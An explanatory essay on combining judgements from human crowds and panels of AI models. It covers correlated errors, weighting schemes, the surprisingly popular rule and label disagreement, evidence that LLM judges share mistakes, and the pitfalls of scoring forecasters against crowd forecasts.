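Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjecture that if all four groups give the same estimates, the workers' errors are uncorrelated. This is false as stated. Suppose four workers look for a shadow that usually, but not always, indicates a tumour, and each judges independently whether it is there. Their answers fit the independent model perfectly, with the shadow in place of the tumour, so every group gives the same estimates. But their errors are correlated, because a shadow without a tumour misleads them all.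 The test therefore can't detect a cue that misleads everyone.

### Recruiting different kinds of workers

It may be easier to avoid dependence than to correct for it afterwards. Cao and colleagues describe three hospitals with 5, 50 and 5 experts, where junior doctors trained by the same senior doctor make similar mistakes. In the extreme case, where everyone at a hospital gives the same answer and the hospitals err independently, the 60 experts count as only 1.4 independent workers because the large hospital decides every vote. They would count as three if each hospital had one vote, as would a smaller group of five experts from each hospital. If each hospital is right 80% of the time, one vote per hospital raises the majority's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

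This calculation assumes that the evaluator knows which workers share errors and that different groups make errors independently. Recruiting from several countries won't help much if workers in all of them consult the same chatbot. Using different chatbots may not help much either, because AI models' errors are highly correlated.

Vempaty and colleagues also vary the questions. To identify a dog's breed, they would ask some workers whether the dog is large or small and others whether its nose is snub or long, then choose the breed that best fits the answers. In their model, this method beats majority vote, and its advantage is larger when workers' observations are independent than when workers share sources.

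### The best single worker

If the evaluator knows nothing about how workers' errors are related, combining their answers can do more harm than good. Take three workers who are right 70%, 70% and 80% of the time, as in the copying example, and use majority vote. The accuracy depends on how their errors overlap:

| How the errors overlap | Majority is right |
| --- | --- |
| No two workers are ever wrong on the same item | 100% |
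| Errors are independent | 82.6% |
| The two weaker workers copy each other | 70% |
| Whenever one worker is wrong, exactly one other is too | 60% |

In the last case, the majority does worse than any of the three workers. Following the best worker gives 80% in all four.

de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, prove a general version of this. When there are two possible truths and two possible decisions, and any pattern of dependence is possible, no rule for combining sources guarantees a better result than using the best source alone. With more options, the safest rule may use several sources, each for the distinctions it makes best.

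The theorem describes the worst case, and real workers' errors rarely follow the worst possible pattern. It also assumes that the evaluator knows how reliable each source is. In the copying example, an evaluator who estimated reliability from agreement rates would choose one of the copiers as the best worker and be right 70% of the time.

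## What happens when most of the crowd is wrong?

Condorcet's theorem also implies that if each worker is wrong more often than right and errors are independent, adding workers makes the majority less accurate. When each worker is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five workers is right 31.7% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 15%. In a crowd of 1,000, about 600 people will give the wrong answer, so the evaluator will see a clear majority for an answer that is almost certainly wrong.

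Workers are more likely to do well on most items and badly on a few that mislead them than to be wrong about everything. For example, the non-experts mistook many grosbeaks for buntings. The table shows how often the majority is right if each worker is right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items and 40% of the time on the rest.

| Workers | Ordinary items | Misleading items | All items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
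| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 24.7% | 84.0% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 15.4% | 83.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Accuracy peaks at about 13 workers and then falls, because adding more workers barely improves accuracy on the ordinary items but keeps reducing it on the misleading ones. An evaluator who compared only crowds of 1, 5 and 11 would see accuracy rise and miss the later decline.

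Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a bias of this kind among 20 art professionals, mostly gallery managers, who estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks. The average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while the majority vote had only a 10% chance of doing so. Expensive works are rare, so guessing low is sensible when you don't recognise a work, but a vote counts that shared knowledge again for every voter.

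The crowd's error can still shrink exponentially as the crowd grows if enough workers are better than chance. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) gives conditions for this, based on how many workers have accuracy clearly above or below 50%. The conditions are looser for the best possible weighted vote than for majority vote, but the weighted vote requires knowing which workers are usually wrong.

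### Why weighting can make things worse

Estimating workers' reliability from their answers works well when few workers are bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* simulated twelve workers, two of them adversarial. With five answers per item, Dawid-Skene labels were right 94.4% of the time, compared with 87.3% for majority vote. When mediocre workers replaced the two adversaries, Dawid-Skene's advantage shrank to 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

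When most workers are wrong, the same methods produce flipped labels, so five workers who are each right 40% of the time will appear to be right 60% of the time.

A crowd that is usually right can cause the same problem. In the earlier example, workers look for a shadow on each scan. Suppose the shadow suggests the right answer on 80% of scans and the wrong one on 20%. Ordinary workers follow the shadow on 90% of scans of each kind, so they are right on 74% overall. The shadow doesn't mislead a specialist, who is right on 90% of both kinds of scan. Two ordinary workers agree with each other on 82% of scans, but each agrees with the specialist on only 69%. The agreement equations therefore estimate the ordinary workers' reliability at 90% and the specialist's at 74%, which swaps their true values.

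The equations have measured how well each worker predicts what the shadow suggests, since that is what most of the crowd is reporting. More scans wouldn't correct this, but a second specialist would help a little. The two specialists would agree on 82% of scans, while two independent workers with reliabilities of 74% should agree on only 62%. The extra agreement would show the evaluator that there are two camps, but the evaluator would need some verified scans to tell which one is right.

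A high probability from the model isn't reassuring either. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with actual accuracy on 39 sets of human answers. Dawid-Skene tended to be overconfident, while majority vote, with the share of votes taken as the probability, was underconfident. On the *rte* dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.8 percentage points for Dawid-Skene and 16.9 for majority vote. Averaging the two methods' probabilities and rescaling the result reduces the gap, but finding the right scale requires verified items.

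### Shared beliefs and shared instructions

Workers' beliefs can push their labels in the same direction. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people on Mechanical Turk to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were, then surveyed their attitudes. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). These beliefs account for roughly a third of the variation in the racism ratings.

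Race itself mattered less. On a five-point scale, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts' offensiveness 3.85 on average, and white participants 3.59. A second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, found weaker associations with beliefs, but in the same direction. Sap and colleagues also found that PerspectiveAPI, a popular system for detecting toxic language, gave anti-Black posts scores that were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale. Anyone who checked the system against a crowd of such people would therefore overestimate its accuracy.

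Instructions can bias a whole crowd at once, since everyone reads the same ones. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 language benchmarks with questions written by crowd workers. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions followed a single pattern of words, as did about 60% of the workers' questions. In one test of how long events last, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the workers' questions. When the researchers collected questions again for two benchmarks without giving examples, the patterns became much less common.

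This makes models look better than they are. On seven of the benchmarks, smaller models trained on all the data scored an average of 56.4 out of 100 on questions that followed the pattern and 52.4 on the others. When Parmar and colleagues trained the models only on questions that followed the pattern, the gap grew from 4 points to 13.7, with averages of 55.9 and 42.2. Larger models were less affected. The workers wrote questions instead of choosing labels, so the study doesn't measure how often instructions cause wrong labels. But hiring more workers would not have made the questions more varied.

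### Fact-checking by balanced crowds

If an evaluator knows which way people are biased, recruiting people with opposite biases can cancel much of the error. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tried this with political bias in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. They took 207 articles from a set supplied by Facebook, which had favoured articles that were widely shared, dealt with civic or health topics, or were suspected by its algorithms of being misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. A crowd of 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines.

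The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other. Politically balanced groups of eight laypeople who could see the publisher's name reached a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower. Groups of 22 reached 0.66. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the crowd was compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than the individual ratings they were compared with. A fourth fact-checker who agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.72 with their average.

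Even so, the crowd did well for people who had done no research, at a cost of about 90 cents per article. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they did not, a group of 26 rated the first one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% to 78% for the others. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but all-Democrat groups did not do significantly better than balanced ones.

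Allen and colleagues point out that the two American parties are about the same size. If one side far outnumbers the other, a simple average could let the majority get falsehoods about a minority accepted as true.

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 articles from ordinary Americans and treated the most common verdict of professional fact-checkers as the truth. A single fact-checker matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Randomly selected or politically balanced crowds stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the crowd's answers reached 68%, on articles where a single fact-checker scored 69.4%.

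*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) discusses possible reasons for the difference. The researchers' articles all came from sources known for publishing false stories, while Facebook's set included mainstream news, which people judge more accurately. Their participants rated each article within 72 hours of publication, often before any fact-check had appeared, whereas many of the articles in the other study were months or years old. They also received the full article instead of the headline and opening lines. People who write false stories want readers to believe them, whereas nobody in Plymouth tried to disguise the ox's weight. A crowd that does well on old, mixed news may therefore do badly on fresh falsehoods, which a platform most needs to catch.

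### The surprisingly popular answer

Political balance won't help if both sides make the same mistake. Prelec and colleagues instead look at whether the people who disagree with the majority expected to be outnumbered. They ask, for example, "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because they know that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people don't know this.

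The *surprisingly popular* rule asks workers for their own answer and for the share of people who will give each answer. It then chooses the answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. To see why this can work, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. The majority says yes either way, so its verdict is uninformative. Suppose also that people know these two percentages and start out thinking that both possibilities are equally likely:

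1. Someone whose own evidence points to yes now thinks that yes has a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. They predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes.
2. Someone whose evidence points to no thinks that yes has a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. They predict that 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% will say yes.
3. Philadelphia is not the capital, so 60% of people say yes and 40% say no. The average prediction is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%.
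4. Yes gets 60% of the votes when people predicted 73%. No gets 40% when they predicted 27%, so the rule chooses no.

If Philadelphia were the capital, "yes" would get 90% of the votes, more than the average prediction of 77%, so the rule would choose "yes".

Weighting votes by confidence doesn't solve the problem. In the real data, people who said yes about Philadelphia were about as confident as those who said no. Prelec and colleagues also construct two questions with identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers, so no rule based only on votes and confidence can get both right.

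The rule depends on an informed minority that foresees the majority's mistake. If nobody knows about Harrisburg, there is no useful disagreement to find. People must also be able to predict others' answers. If two thirds of them gave up and predicted an even split, the average prediction in the example would fall to 58%, and the rule would choose yes. The minority can also be wrong. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and know that few others do, while everyone else thinks hardly anybody believes it. If the average prediction is 6%, the theory is surprisingly popular, and the rule would choose it.

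Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items: 150 about state capitals, 80 trivia questions, 80 skin lesions judged by dermatologists and 180 about artwork prices. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. On the 290 items for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It made 48% fewer errors than majority vote on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia, where people tended to predict nearly even splits.

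Many of these items were unusually favourable to the rule. Every state-capital question asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, and the researchers chose the trivia questions so that the majority would get about half of them wrong. The majority is usually right on ordinary items, so the rule has fewer errors to correct.

People could manipulate the rule by predicting a low share for the answer they want to win. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec proposed in 2004, discourages this by rewarding accurate predictions. It also rewards surprisingly popular answers, by scoring each answer with the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" scores about 0.4 and "yes" about −0.2. In theory, people maximise their scores by being honest, even though nobody checks the answers.

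*Minimal pivoting*, by Palley and Soll, applies a similar idea to probabilities. It moves the mean forecast away from what people expected the mean to be. If the mean is 65% and people expected 75%, the combined forecast falls below 65%. Wang and colleagues found that it did well on some datasets but not consistently.

### One label or many?

If workers disagree about whether a post is offensive, there may be no correct answer for the majority to get wrong. Dataset builders have usually treated such disagreement as noise and removed it by combining the answers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) summarises the case against this practice, citing work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski on whether one text implies another. They found that people still disagreed as more ratings were collected, and that noise alone could not explain the disagreement.

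*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling and argues that disagreement is information about how different people see the world. It argues that statistical models of reliability wrongly treat this variety as error. The scan example shows how that could happen, because the models assign low reliability to anyone who often disagrees with the crowd, whether that person is careless, better informed or from a different culture.

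In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common methods of filtering out unreliable workers on two datasets in which the original researchers had identified spammers by other means. In one, 123 people rated the harmfulness of 350 texts. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experiences. The methods often removed dissenters instead of spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. The methods tend to miss someone who always gives the most common answer, because that person can get a high agreement score. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of workers, although spammers made up 15% and 19% of the two groups.

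A developer who wants to know what people think has good reason to keep all the answers. An evaluator can then compare a model's probabilities with the share of people who gave each answer. If 60% of people find a post offensive, a model that gives "offensive" a probability of 60% gets a perfect score. If the evaluator keeps only the majority's label, a model that gives it 99% scores higher than one that gives it 60%. The developer can also calculate the majority label later if it's needed, but couldn't recover the full set of answers from that label alone.

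One label makes sense for systems that have to apply one rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes *descriptive* labelling, which asks for workers' own beliefs, from *prescriptive* labelling, which asks them to apply a belief stated in the guidelines. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as an example of where prescriptive labelling is appropriate. If a platform bans a list of slurs, a worker who finds one of them harmless should still mark it as banned. Disagreement then means that someone has made a mistake or that the guidelines are unclear. Combining workers' answers can't settle whose belief goes into the guidelines, so the developer still has to decide that.

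The choice also depends on why people disagree. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) recommends a single label, weighted by accuracy, when workers differ in skill and the answer can be verified. It recommends keeping the full distribution when answers differ systematically with race, gender or political allegiance. For an item with a correct answer, the distribution can mislead as much as the majority. If 60% of people think that Philadelphia is the capital, a model shouldn't learn to say that it probably is.

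Even when a question has several valid answers, some labels will be mistakes. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) mentions misread guidelines and lapses of attention. One way to find these mistakes is to ask workers to explain their labels and later show them their own explanations. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) counts a label as an error if the worker no longer thinks the explanation makes sense. This can catch a slip without penalising an unusual opinion, but it won't catch a false belief that the worker still holds.

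Estimating a distribution also takes far more answers than estimating a majority label. If opinion is split 60 to 40, the share measured from five people will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, and from 100 people by about 5. The distribution also describes only the kind of people who took part. Sap and colleagues tried to recruit a diverse sample, but 85% of their larger group were white, and there were twice as many liberals as conservatives.

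## Can a panel of AI models serve as the crowd?

Collecting a hundred human answers for every item is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly ask AI models instead. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a Google model make 5,003 judgements about essays, chatbot replies and other texts. The judgements took about 16 minutes and cost about $20, or 0.4 cents each. Having laypeople rate news articles cost Allen and colleagues about 90 cents per article.

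A single model may have quirks, such as a preference for long answers, so developers often combine models from several companies in a panel, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models did better than single large judges on six datasets, but Kohli's own results are less encouraging.

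### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, whether one short text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On the 1,000 items from MNLI, the main dataset, the models were wrong between 28% and 36% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the formula for the effective number of votes, the nine models count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones. At the same average correlation, five models would count as 1.96, and a panel of any size would count as no more than 2.6.

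All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, they would all have been right on about 29 items and would almost certainly never have all been wrong.

The table shows this dataset and three others of 1,000 items each. SNLI has the same task as MNLI. The task in AlphaNLI is to choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it is to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The last column comes from a simulation in which judges had the same confusion matrices as the real ones but made their errors independently.

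| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best judge | Majority vote with independent errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Item difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall in the MNLI simulation, which gave judges separate confusion matrices for items of low, medium and high difficulty. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, and an item that is easy for people can be hard for models.

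Rewording the question, reversing the order of the options and making the models' answers more random each left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven developers didn't help either, and gave 1.93 effective votes. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, with a correlation of 0.60.

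However, the best judge is a demanding standard, because identifying it requires an answer key and it changed from Qwen3-32B on MNLI to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. The panel beat the average judge, which was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, by 4.5 percentage points. The earlier study by Verga and colleagues looked more favourable because it compared panels with the average judge.

### Can better weights help?

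Kohli tried two established alternatives to majority vote. The Dawid-Skene model scored 70.7% on MNLI, worse than majority vote. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires an answer key, never gained more than 0.2 points. A third method, which based the weights on correlations between judges' errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but fell 2.5 points below majority vote on AlphaNLI.

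Another approach is to model the influences that judges share. A *confounder* is an influence other than quality that affects several judges' scores, such as the length of an answer. Suppose one judge's score is q + b and another's is q + 3b, where q is the answer's quality and b is a bonus for length. Their average is q + 2b, which still contains the bonus. But three times the first score minus the second is 2q, so the right weights remove the bonus.

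Zhao and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, called CARE, in 2025. According to Kohli, it models the correlations between judges and reduces the error of the combined score by up to 25%. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as other weighting schemes but did not test it. The example suggests that CARE could work only if the judges gave different bonuses for length, because no weights could separate an identical bonus from quality. Someone also has to decide which of the shared influences is quality, and the scores alone may not be enough to tell, just as workers' answers could not show whether the workers were tracking a tumour or a shadow.

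### An answer key made by people

In the three language datasets, the "correct" answer is whichever one most of 100 people chose. The panel's 72.0% on MNLI therefore measures how often it matched a human crowd, which is not necessarily how often it was right. Of the 51 items on which all nine judges were "wrong", 36 came from the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. On average, 35% of the people chose the panel's answer on these 51 items.

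Mistakes in the key also make judges' errors look correlated. Suppose that nine judges err independently and are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items, but the key is wrong on 10% of items. On those items, most of the judges will be right but marked wrong. Each judge will appear to be wrong on 18% of all items, and the correlation between their errors will appear to be 0.39, almost exactly what Kohli measured, although the true correlation is zero.

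This can't explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and the key is least likely to be wrong, the panel still counted as only 2.67 judges. The number was even lower on RewardBench, whose answers do not come from a vote by 100 people. But errors in the key may account for part of the correlation on the language datasets. An evaluator who only wants to know what most people would say can ignore this problem, because the human majority is then the right answer by definition.

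Kohli estimates that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on these datasets, about twice as many as the models. That comparison favours people because the answer key is their own majority vote, so when an item has two possible answers, most of them are always counted as right.

### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak comparison, though, because people also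 find some wrong answers more tempting than others.

Models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed. Errors in the answer key could be part of the reason. Two perfect models would be marked wrong only where the key was wrong, and they would always give the same answer there.

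Models from different companies may not make errors independently. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Shared mistakes matter even when a single model provides the answer key. Suppose that model is right on 80% of questions, the model being tested is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%, so both are right on 55%. If their wrong answers match on a third of the questions both get wrong, they agree on another 5%, and the tested model scores 60%, which is its true accuracy. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those questions, it scores 64%. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. The judges underrated stronger models, because a judge can't recognise the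 correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

### Polling models for facts

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling makes models' answers to yes-or-no questions more accurate. They sampled five open models 25 times each per question at each of two *temperatures* (settings that control how random the answers are). The questions included 100 on common sense, 100 on facts, 100 on events after the models' training and 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems.

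They compared five ways of combining the answers: majority vote, the single most confident answer, votes weighted by confidence, votes weighted by predicted popularity, and the surprisingly popular rule. None was consistently better than taking one sample. On the factual questions, for instance, a majority vote among a model's own samples raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% but left the larger GPT-OSS-120B at 80%. Pooling the answers of all five models did not consistently help either.

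Repeated samples from one model mostly give the same answer. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, a model's most common answer changed in only 2.9% of cases. Taking more samples identifies the model's most common answer more precisely, which helps only if that answer is usually right.

On the exam questions, single samples were right between 10% and 28% of the time, far less often than a coin toss, so majority voting could be expected to lower accuracy. It lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 11.7% to 8.7%. However, the exam's creators had screened out questions that leading models could already answer, so these 35 questions were partly selected for mistakes that models share. On the questions about later events, every method did about as well as chance. With 100 questions, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest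 gain.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether models agree even when there is no right answer. They showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D for each. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. The measure accounts for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick "A" could not alone produce this result. These models must have responded to the strings in similar ways, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. Models can therefore agree without any shared knowledge, but the experiment does not measure how many of their mistakes on real questions arise this way.

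The researchers published a later version, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Its summary concludes a little more cautiously that polling "usually" does not make answers more truthful, though agreement may still be a useful warning that a question needs checking.

### A panel that worked

The most favourable evidence comes from reasoning problems. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and then compared ways of choosing one. In the panel method, three other models each solved the problem without seeing the 12 solutions. The method then selected the solution whose final answer matched the answers of the most panel members.

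Liu compared the panel with several *verifiers*, models trained to recognise correct solutions. Some were *process reward models*, which score a solution step by step. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each method chose a correct solution. MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems, AIME 2024 has 30 harder competition problems, and GPQA has 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
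| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer among the 12 | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Best process reward model | 94.6 | 50.0 | 32.3 |
| AceMath, which scores whole solutions | 95.6 | 56.7 | 30.3 |
| Panel of other models | 96.6 | 56.7 | 35.9 |
| Perfect choice among the 12 | 98.6 | 56.7 | 53.0 |

On MATH-500, the panel was significantly better than the process reward models, but its lead over AceMath could be due to chance. Its lead over the best process reward model on GPQA could also be due to chance. GPQA was a hard test for the verifiers because they had been trained mainly on mathematics.

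Part of the panel's advantage came from the strength of its members. Liu also tested four models that answered the problems directly. On AIME 2024, dropping Claude or Kimi from this group lowered accuracy from 70% to 50%, while dropping Qwen or DeepSeek raised it to 77%. To separate diversity from strength, Liu compared groups of different models with repeated samples from a single model, averaging the single-model results over the same four models. Using different models changed accuracy by +12.5 to +16.7 percentage points on AIME 2024, but by −0.8 to +3.6 on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

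The panel did not always beat its best member, either. On a set of programming problems, the panel's choice was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the best single model. Liu acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in strength, which agrees with Kohli's finding.

### Many ways to be wrong

Liu's models were no more independent than Kohli's. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.52 for models from one family and 0.68 for repeated samples of one model. By the usual formula, four models with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to 1.7 independent models.

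The difference was the number of possible answers. Two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, but on a problem whose answer is a number they may give different ones, so the correct answer can win without a majority. In the earlier example, five workers are each right 40% of the time, and their majority is usually wrong on yes-or-no questions. If their wrong answers never coincide, two correct answers are enough to win, and the crowd gives at least two correct answers 66.3% of the time.

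Liu gives a formula for the probability that a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer. Let M be the number of models, a their average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, and s the probability that a model that is wrong makes the most common mistake. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability is

s^M × Πⱼ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0, 1, …, M − 1.

The product is the probability that all M models are wrong. For four models that are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.47, this probability is 11.4%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. On a yes-or-no question s is 1, so the panel is unanimously wrong 11.4% of the time. If s is 0.5, the panel is unanimously wrong 0.7% of the time, although the models' errors are just as correlated.

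The results broadly fit this explanation. Liu's four models were unanimous on 85% of the MATH-500 problems and right on 99.5% of those. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, they were unanimous on 48% of questions but right on only 70.2% of those. On GPQA, six of their unanimous answers were marked wrong. Two of these were grading mistakes, and the others came from shared habits, such as reporting energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

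Models can give the same wrong answer even when many answers are possible. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a mathematics problem wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The advantage also extends beyond mathematics. *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* (2024) extends the Dawid-Skene model to open-ended factual questions, using the language models' stated probabilities and the similarity in meaning between their answers. On three datasets, this method was better than earlier ones at identifying true answers and declining to give false ones.

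A panel is most promising when its members are about equally good, nobody knows which is best, and mistakes can take many forms. It is a poor choice when most models get a yes-or-no question wrong, or when a few questions with verified answers would show that one model is clearly better than the rest.

### Newer models

Liu repeated the main test with a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.8, and the results hardly changed. The stronger panel had little room to improve because it still had to choose among Qwen's 12 solutions to each problem. On 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, none of the 12 was correct.

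*Frontier LLMs disagree on 67% of real-world fact checks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares five verdicts on each claim, from systems that include GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The high disagreement rate doesn't mean that newer models have become more independent, because frequent disagreement doesn't require much independence. If each of five systems independently gave the usual verdict 80% of the time, all five would give it on only 33% of claims (0.8⁵). The disagreement rate also doesn't measure how often the systems make the same mistake.

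In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch compared the mistakes of three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with those of Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of graded texts. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated it in 94.8%. The models shared these errors even though Jev's different design might be expected to produce different ones. The researchers did not test the companies' most powerful models.

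The answer key again came from human ratings, and the raters had often disagreed about the items in question. But the judges also shared a bias that is hard to attribute to a few ambiguous items. In one set, essays by people learning English, 36% of the human raters' scores were at the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the scores from Jev or any of the three language models. The models may not have known conventions that the raters followed. Combining the judges didn't solve the problem. The median verdict wasn't significantly more accurate than the best judge in any of the nine sets of texts.

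Another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched 51% of the human scores on the essays, about as often as one human rater matched the others. Jev and the three language models matched between 13% and 30%. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why Decider did so much better.

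## What does scoring an AI forecaster against a crowd forecast measure?

Scoring a model by its distance from a crowd forecast, as in the Mars example, measures how closely the model matches the crowd. This can differ a lot from how accurate the model is.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 and the crowd's forecast is 0.7. The table compares four forecasts by their squared distance from the crowd's forecast and their expected Brier score against the outcome.

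| Forecast | Squared distance from the crowd | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

When scored against a crowd forecast, a model that gives the true probability does worse than one that copies the crowd, and no better than one that answers 50%. This scoring therefore penalises a model for forecasting better than the crowd.

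If f is the model's forecast, c the crowd's and p the true probability, then

(f − c)² = (f − p)² + (c − p)² − 2(f − p)(c − p).

Here (f − p)² is the model's error, which the evaluator wants to measure, and (c − p)² is the crowd's error, which is the same for every model. The remaining term shrinks the distance when the model and the crowd err in the same direction. If each model's errors average zero and are unrelated to the crowd's, this term cancels out over many questions, and the model closest to the crowd is also the most accurate. But a model that has read the same news as the crowd, or the crowd's own forecasts, will share some of the crowd's errors, and those shared errors will improve its score.

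### The case for using the crowd

A crowd forecast is available immediately and carries more information than a single yes-or-no outcome. In the example, the accurate model's expected Brier score is 0.04 better than the copier's, but on any one question its score is either 0.08 better or 0.32 worse. It would take about 36 such questions, with independent outcomes, for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. Scoring against the crowd removes this noise, but in this example it also ranks the copier above the accurate model every time.

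Under ForecastBench's original rule, Karger and colleagues provisionally scored each model against the crowd's latest forecast, which could be months newer than the model's own. The provisional score therefore partly measured how well a model predicted where the crowd was heading. If the crowd in the example later moves from 0.7 to 0.8, both models are 0.1 away from it, and if it moves any further towards 0.9, the accurate model scores better.

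### ForecastBench's current rules

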